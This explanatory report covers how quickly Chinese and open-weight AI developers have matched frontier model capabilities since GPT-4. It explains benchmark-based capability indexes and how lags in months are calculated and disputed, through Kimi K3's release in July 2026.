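# How Fast Frontier AI Capabilities Have Spread to Fast Followers Since 2023

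## Leaders, followers and the question of a lasting lead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. OpenAI set the frontier in March 2023 with GPT-4, and American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have held it since. Other developers in the United States, China and France, called fast followers, keep matching the leading models' capabilities soon after the leaders demonstrate them. The lag is the time between a leader first reaching a level of capability and a follower first matching it. It is a matter of months, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

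Leading companies spend enormous sums to get ahead, but it is not obvious what they gain if rivals catch up within months. Answering that requires some idea of what a model is, who makes models, and what spreads when a capability "diffuses".

### How developers make a large language model

Most of the models in this contest are large language models, programs that take in text, and now often images or sound, and write a reply one small piece at a time. Each one contains a neural network, which is many layers of simple calculating units connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and the biggest models have trillions of these. Training sets the weights automatically, in two main stages that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries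 and international organisations.

Pre-training is the first stage. Developers collect and clean a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which captures a great deal of grammar, fact and style but can only continue a text. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions. For a leading model, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

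Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers so that it produces more like them. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score can come from people choosing between two answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code works. Developers have relied heavily on these automatic checks to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

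Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time when people use them, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs. They rate post-training as needing moderate computing power but a lot of labour. That probably helps followers somewhat, since know-how spreads more easily than chips, though large-scale reinforcement learning also needs many chips.

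The usual yardstick for the size of a training effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to predict the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the published figure. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

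Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token (a design called a mixture of experts), and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to train it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate and about a sixth of Epoch's figure for GPT-4.

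Training compute also excludes the experiments that came before the finished model's training runs. Experiments take most of the compute that AI companies pay for, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put the full cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Closed and open-weight models

All this spending produces a file of numbers. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so its owner has to decide who may have it.

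A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls. Customers reach it through an app or through a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests, and they never see its weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and train them further. People often call such models "open source", but this is inexact because the developers seldom publish the training data or the training code. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an enthusiastic piece in a Chinese state newspaper, acknowledges that the phrase mainly means open weights. The distinction between open weights and open source matters for the spread of capabilities because a hospital or a start-up that downloads the weights can use and alter the model but could not repeat the training that produced it.

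A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes of memory in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter. Compression reduces this, but the full model is still too large to run on a laptop.

Developers of closed and open-weight models also earn money differently. Companies sell closed models through subscriptions, business licences and per-token charges, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) explains. A company that gives its weights away can still charge for running the model, as Moonshot does. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 at a third of what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5, one of the leading closed models. But where the licence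 allows, other firms can host the same weights and charge less than the company that trained them. In exchange, according to Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist whom DW interviewed, the developer gets a worldwide community that tests and improves the model.

Open release is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. But a company can suspend and later restore access to a closed model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, includes a notice that access to Fable 5 "has been restored".

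### The companies

The leaders are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Their American followers are Meta (Llama and, more recently, Muse) and Elon Musk's company xAI (Grok). The main Chinese followers are DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), and MiniMax. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. The table lists some of these companies' releases but omits many.

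| Date | Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Open-weight |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google | Closed |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | Open-weight |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Anthropic | Closed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Open-weight |
| September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Closed |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open-weight |
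| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | Closed |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | Open-weight |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | Closed |
| June 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | Open-weight |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Closed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open-weight |
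| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | Open-weight |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open-weight |

"Leader" and "follower" describe positions, and companies move between them. Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI before its latest generation, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu presented that model in October as Google's strongest, and general release followed on 10 November with Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). From the other direction, Kimi K3 came third for overall intelligence in July 2026 in the tests of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, behind only Claude Fable 5 and a version of GPT-5.6. (The report of that ranking is Xinhua's, and Xinhua is a state news agency with a national success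 to celebrate, but the ranking itself is not.)

The leaders in the table are mostly American companies with closed models and the followers mostly Chinese companies with open ones, but there are several exceptions. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the path forward, but less than two years later Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, while reportedly planning to open versions of its new models "eventually". The Chinese search company Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, drew wide attention in early 2025. Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others closed. Epoch AI concludes from such reversals that the future gap between open models and the frontier depends heavily on which companies choose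 to be open, which is as much a business decision as a technical one.

### Three meanings of diffusion

Writers on AI use "diffusion" for at least three different events: replication, in which a rival builds a capability for itself; access, in which people outside the developers become able to obtain it; and adoption, in which it comes into use across an economy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on a widely read American blog, argues that most advances by one country quickly diffuse to the other or are stolen. The essay is referring to replication, which involves perhaps a dozen organisations. A rival can work out the method from published clues, train on the leader's outputs (distillation), or hire people who know how. Replication need not change much for anyone else. When xAI released Grok 4, the public gained one more closed service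 to pay for and whatever price competition it brought.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies, tracks how quickly frontier capabilities become widely accessible, among other things. Access comes in degrees. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited a model of a class it called Mythos to a handful of organisations because it considered the model too disruptive for general use. Less than three months later, on 9 June, the company released a version with added safeguards to the public as Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers could then use the model on Anthropic's terms. Downloadable weights give users more access than that, because users no longer need the developer's continuing permission.

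AI use has spread more slowly and less evenly than AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but that adoption remained uneven. In some countries more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent. Free model weights alone evidently do not close that gap, because people also need hardware, internet connections, skills, and work that the model can do in a language it handles well.

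Evidence for one kind of progress in AI, whether capability, access or adoption, is easily taken as evidence for another. Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and offers this as a sign of "tangible results worldwide". Downloads show access, but the count does not distinguish between those that may lead to a working product and those that may lead only to an afternoon's testing. Adoption can also spread without the best models. DW describes Chinese firms building on "good enough" technology and getting it into businesses, government services and consumer devices on a large scale.

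### Whether a short lead can pay

An economic lead is the extra profit or output that a company or country gains from having better AI than its rivals. The question is whether it can last when rivals keep catching up technically.

Graylin thinks the technical lead is already worth little to most buyers. He told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of one or two per cent in quality does not justify paying ten to twenty times as much. The 98 per cent figure does not come from a survey, and the remaining customers may be the ones with the most to spend. A bank looking for flaws in its software, for example, has good reason to pay for the model that finds the last few. Graylin's argument also depends on the difference in quality staying small for the work people want done.

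A leading company can stay ahead even if followers soon match each of its models, as long as it has released a better one by then. It always has the best product on the market, and it can use its newest models in its own research before anyone else has their equal. Whether that makes a good business depends on how much the company can earn from each model before followers match it, compared with the cost of the next one.

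The calculation is different for countries because adoption matters much more. According to DW, Washington regards the frontier as decisive for military, economic and technological power. Astral Codex Ten describes a nearly opposite Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". China accepts somewhat weaker models for as long as American chips are better, and aims to win by building AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. The essay acknowledges that this description rests mostly on private conversations, so it is better treated as an informed interpretation than as documented policy. If the description is correct, a country could have the best models year after year and still see its share of world output fall.

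According to the same essay, the Chinese plan to wait makes sense if models become steadily more valuable as they improve, but much less sense if AI at some point becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. The first country to reach that point might do so much in the months before the next one did that robots and drones built around older models would hardly matter.

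## How a lag is measured in months

Measuring a follower's lag in months requires knowing how capable its best model is and when the leaders first had a model that capable. Release dates are mostly public, but capability is harder to measure. The usual evidence is benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which each model scores between 0 and 100 per cent. A benchmark seldom stays useful for long. Every leading model now gets nearly full marks on tests that were difficult for GPT-4, while GPT-4 would score close to zero on today's hardest tests. Evaluators also rarely run every model on every test. Comparing models from 2023 to 2026 therefore requires a way to put scores from different tests on one scale.

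### From many tests to one scale

Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, does this for students who have sat different exams. Each student has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The constant e is about 2.718. The formula produces an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 per cent and two units raise it to 88 per cent, while one unit less lowers it to 27 per cent. For AI, the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks.

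The formula can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A solves half the tasks on an easy test and 27 per cent on a medium one, so the medium test is one unit harder than the easy one. Model B solves half of the medium test, which puts it one unit above A. B also solves 27 per cent of a hard test, so the hard test is one unit harder than the medium one. Model C takes only the hard test and solves half of it. C is therefore two units above A and should solve about 88 per cent of the easy test.

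Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. The calculation did not use release dates or training compute, so it did not assume the steady rise in capability over time that they found.

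Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and the slope multiplies the difference between a model's capability and that difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better than WeirdML at separating models whose capabilities are close to that difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

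The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a score is informative only when compared with other models' scores.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simpler version of the same theory. It treats each task as a separate exam question, which a model passes or fails, and gives all tasks the same slope. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. A model 200 points above a task's difficulty has odds of three to one, or a 75 per cent chance. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5,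 so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The ECI derives its weights from the data, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish between models.

Both scales reduce a model to one number, which is convenient but hides differences between its skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a software engineering benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images, while Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. A follower's lag in programming can therefore be quite different from its overall lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding,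 the programming of what users see on a website. But OpenAI had passed Kimi K3's overall level on the ECI four months earlier.

### Working out the lag of Kimi K2.6

With a common scale, the lag is a subtraction. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this rule to compare open-weight models with closed ones:

lag = follower's release date − date when a leader first scored at least as high

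Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI is 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published in May. The first closed model in the table with at least that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. The best closed model before then was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.2. K2.6's lag is the five months between Gemini 3 Pro's release and its own.

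On a graph of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between leader and follower, and the score gap is the vertical distance. On the day Moonshot released K2.6, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so K2.6 was 6.1 points behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, although the lag had grown by only three days.

The number of months a capability gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. A gap of 6.1 points is about five months of progress at the faster pace and about a year at the slower one. If progress speeds up, followers can keep the same lag in months while the gap in capability widens.

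The precision of "five months" depends on how exact the scores are. In Epoch AI's May table, the uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. In data from 1 September, after Epoch had added models and results, it runs from 149.4 to 152.6, with a central estimate of 151.0. The table below repeats the subtraction for each of these values, treating the closed models' scores as exact.

| K2.6's score | First closed model at that level | Its release date | Lag |
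|---|---|---|---|
| May, central: 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| May, low end: 148.4 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 months |
| May, high end: 159.3 | None by 20 April 2026 | – | 0 |
| September, central: 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| September, low end: 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 months |
| September, high end: 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |

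The May range of zero to eight months overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because errors in different models' scores are correlated. The models share benchmarks, so a change in the estimated difficulty of a few hard tests moves all the strong models' scores up or down together and hardly changes their order. GPT-5's own interval in the May table ran from 146.4 to 157.6, even though Epoch had set its score to 150, which suggests that much of the uncertainty was about the scale as a whole. In the September data, the two models with fixed scores have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. This is closer to what measuring a lag requires, and it may explain much of why the range narrowed.

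To allow for shared errors, Epoch AI draws many random resamples of its benchmark results, recalculates the whole scale for each one, and compares the open-weight model with each past leader within the same recalculation. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. This generous standard gives an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026, while a stricter rule that requires a higher central score gives six. The generous standard also makes it easier for a follower to count as level when Epoch can measure it less precisely.

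Epoch also averages the lag over every day in the period, whereas yaroslavvb measures it only on days when a new model takes the lead among open-weight models. Between those releases, the lag grows by one day each day. On 28 May, K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in Epoch's table, more than six months after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

The lag also depends on whether it is measured against the leaders' actual releases or a smooth trend. Leaders' scores rise in jumps, and K2.6 scored above GPT-5 Pro but below Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's straight trend line for the leaders reached K2.6's September score of 151.0 around the end of August 2025, which puts K2.6 between seven and eight months behind. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only "five months" may mistakenly think that K2.6 equalled Gemini 3 Pro.

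### Looking back and looking forward

K2.6's five-month lag measures how long ago the leaders first reached the level of today's best follower. Investors and governments usually want to know how long it will take a follower to match today's leader.

Forward-looking and backward-looking measures can give different lags, as Gemini 3 Pro shows. In April 2026 no open-weight model had matched it, so the length of its lead over them was still unknown. On Epoch's September scores, the first to match it was Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, giving a forward-looking lag of eight months from Gemini 3 Pro's release. K2.6's backward-looking lag had been five months.

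Only the backward-looking question can be answered right away, because the follower that will match today's leader does not exist yet. An average of past waits can support a forecast, but it is easy to get wrong. If an analyst counts only the leaders that followers have already matched, the average comes out too short because it leaves out the slowest cases, where the wait is not over.

Axios reported that American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Such an estimate measures how long ago American developers reached Chinese developers' current level. It does not mean that the American lead will last another six to twelve months.

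The measured lag also depends on which models count as followers. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed Chinese model, passed Gemini 3 Pro's score on 19 May 2026, two months before the open-weight Kimi K3 did. Gemini 3 Pro's lead lasted six months over Chinese models and eight over open-weight ones. CAISI compares countries, while Epoch compares open models with closed ones, so their figures can differ even if both are accurate. They happen to agree closely on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier, and Epoch's September score for it also suggests a match with GPT-5 and nearly the same lag.

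### Errors that lengthen or shorten a lag

The choice of index can affect a measured lag more than the uncertainty in a model's score does. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and yaroslavvb, using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, found that it was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model at its level. By Epoch's September scores, it was almost seven months behind, and still six at the top of the interval around its score. The two indexes contain different tests and weight them differently, so a lag measured on one is a poor check on a trend measured on the other.

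Luck tends to make measured lags too long. The first model to reach a given score has often scored slightly above its true ability, and evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so the leaders have more chances of a lucky result. K2.6's September interval implies a typical error of about one point. If five equally capable models each have an independent error of that size, the highest score among them will on average be about 1.2 points too high, which equals about a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The net effect is smaller because luck also raises the top score among several followers.

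Poor hosting also lengthens the measured lag. Evaluators reach a closed model through its developer's own service, but they must run an open-weight model themselves or pay another company to, and a small configuration error can lower its score without anyone noticing. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings, then checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a set of advanced science questions. This is good practice, though not always possible. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities together, they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider interval than their estimates for the other models. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure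 their full ability, so the comparison puts those models further ahead than their publicly sold versions would be.

Leaving out untested models can make the lag look too long if they are followers or too short if they are leaders. Epoch's May table includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, but has no ECI score for it because Epoch requires results from at least four benchmarks. If that model's true score was 151.6 or more, K2.6's lag was nearly nine months rather than five. Leaving out models that companies never release also makes the lag look shorter, as does tuning models to well-known public tests, which Epoch suspects is more common among developers of open-weight models.

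Recalculating the index can change a lag in either direction, even when nobody has retested the follower. Between May and September, the ECI of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 rose from 149.9 to 150.9, which moved it from just below GPT-5 to just above GPT-5 Pro. The first closed model at its level was then Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-5, and its lag fell from eight months to under five. An index built from today's hard tests also bunches the models of 2023 near the bottom, in an order that is largely noise, so yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini, which the index had placed above open-weight models that were stronger when it came out.

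Release dates are only a proxy for when developers first had a capability. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, so the choice of date changes its lag by eleven days. The difference can be much larger for a leading model. Epoch's table lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI did not release the model until 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, was seven and a half months behind counting from o3's release, or more than eleven months behind if the December 2024 version of o3 was already as good as the released one.

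## Measured lags from GPT-4 to late 2026

Chinese and open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Since mid-2024, their best models have mostly been between one and eight months behind, depending on the date and whose tests are used. The table's ECI rows use the same subtraction as for Kimi K2.6. In CAISI's rows, the lag runs from the American model that CAISI judged most similar.

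| Follower | Released | First leading model at that level | Scores from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | ECI | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | ECI | 2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | ECI | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | ECI | 7 months |
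| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | ECI | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | ECI | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1 month |

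Epoch AI's revisions could easily change the lag in an ECI row by a month or two. DeepSeek-R1's lag is only one month because o1 was the first model to outscore it, by a small margin.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI considers the open-weight DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, the first Chinese model to match it. DeepSeek-V2 has an ECI of 125 and GPT-4 has 126, a difference Epoch AI considers within the noise.

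The 14-month lag reflects how far ahead GPT-4 was as well as how slow the followers were. Anthropic, now one of the leaders, did not pass GPT-4 until March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.8. DeepSeek was only about two months behind Anthropic.

In 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. That roughly fit how long open models took to match GPT-4, but not the gaps that followed. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch later rated as level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There was no measurable gap for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September and the leading score rose to almost nine points above Llama's.

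DeepSeek-R1 closed most of that distance on 20 January 2025. It scored about 139, clearly above o1-mini, then four months old, and a little below the full o1, then one month old. But R1's timing made it look stronger than it was, because OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 141, eleven days later. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind overall at that point, though it matched some key abilities much sooner.

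### The second half of 2025

The lag was still short in July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored within two points of OpenAI's o3. The top Chinese score then hardly rose for the rest of the year. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored about 145, the same as the July model, while the top American score rose from o3's 147 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI gave no lag in months, and a single number would have been awkward because the results varied by test. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4, then almost six months old, by five points on a graduate-level science test and by about 18 on one set of mathematics problems, but lost to it by ten points on a test of repairing real software.

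By mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old. On Epoch's May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

### Why Epoch reports both three months and seven

Epoch AI's US-China series, with data up to December 2025, gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its open-closed series gave an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch notes that almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so it seems odd at first that one average is about twice the other.

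Much of the difference probably comes from how Epoch averages the lag. It averages over every day in the US-China series, but averaged over levels of capability in the October series. Suppose followers reach the first two points of a scale 14 months late and the next ten points three months late. The average over the 12 points is under five months, even if the first two points covered most of the period. The wait for followers to match GPT-4 covered few points but many days, so it counts for much more in the US-China figure.

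The two series also define a match differently. The US-China series treats models as level if their scores are within one ECI point. The October series accepts any difference that is not statistically significant, and early scores can be uncertain by several points. Llama 3.1 also counts as a follower in the open-versus-closed comparison but as an American model in the US-China comparison.

In May 2026 Epoch AI updated its estimate of the open-closed lag to four months for the period since January, and noted that this was slightly more than before. This is weak evidence that the lag is widening, because the October average was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch had since switched from averaging over levels to averaging over days. The average score gap was eight ECI points in May (interval 7 to 11), compared with seven in October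 (interval 0 to 14). At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points represent about seven months of progress, so the stricter six-month estimate that Epoch also gave in May looks more accurate.

In October Epoch also warned that the current gap probably looked too large, because it had too few results to score some recent open models. The warning was right, as Qwen3-235B Thinking, which had no ECI at the time, later scored well above the DeepSeek model that had represented the open frontier.

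### CAISI and DeepSeek on the same model

In the spring of 2026, estimates of how far a single model lagged the American frontier differed most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, but its published benchmark results implied a shorter lag. CAISI read them as placing V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

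The choice of tests explains most of this. On public mathematics and science tests, CAISI's results are close to DeepSeek's. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on a set of olympiad science problems, and was one percentage point behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An index built only from those five tests would have matched V4 with a model from February. V4 did much worse on CAISI's tests of abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software engineering, the last of which used a private benchmark.

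The measured lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. Strong models now score above 90 per cent on the mathematics tests, so these tests do little to separate them. CAISI gives mathematics a fifth of the total weight, which limits how much V4's near-perfect results there could raise its overall score. A developer that reports many tests of the kind its model does well on will get a shorter lag without misreporting any result. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results, which is an advantage over a developer's selection.

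Critics questioned CAISI's neutrality. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasted the widening gap it reported with the roughly constant gap on Artificial Analysis's index. A commenter quoted in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a forum discussion, noted that V4 lost most heavily on tests that only the American government could run. The commenter thought V4 was probably tuned for public benchmarks, but acknowledged that the tests might instead have favoured American models.

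There is little evidence for the suspicion, though it is a reasonable one to have when a government body compares its own country's products with a rival's. Of the two tests the commenter named, CAISI lists only PortBench, a software engineering benchmark, as non-public. V4 also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, whose semi-private questions belong to an independent foundation. Epoch AI, using different tests and a different weighting, also places V4 near GPT-5. The Decoder's point about the trend is stronger, because CAISI itself writes that the American lead "tends to" be roughly eight months, which fits a steady gap better than a widening one.

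Two months later, CAISI's figure was lower, at about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would make the lag two months at most. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

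The fall from eight months to six is hard to interpret because CAISI's tests changed between the two assessments. The July assessment has no abstract reasoning field and does not list ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had one of its worst results. Small testing choices can also affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

### Gaps in per cent

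Some widely quoted comparisons contain no lag at all. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, and Caixin Global (2026) summarised this as near parity. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the gap was 39 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings,

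chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the leading model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, and many users would not notice it. But the percentage of votes does not reveal how old the Chinese model's level of ability is.

The "2.7 per cent" is even less informative than the 39 points because it depends on the leading ratings being around 1,450, an arbitrary level. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, even though each model would win as many votes as before.

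Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes a similar figure. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap between the two countries averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

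Such figures may well reflect real progress, but where scores are percentages of tasks solved, the gaps also shrink as tests become too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 99 and 96 per cent on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest. On PortBench they scored 78 and 44. A ranking that relies on tests like the mathematics contest will show near parity whatever the lag is.

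### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had gone

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with a score of 57. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), it led Arena's ranking for front-end code with 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's newest model. By the formula above, K3 would win about 57 per cent of votes against Fable 5.

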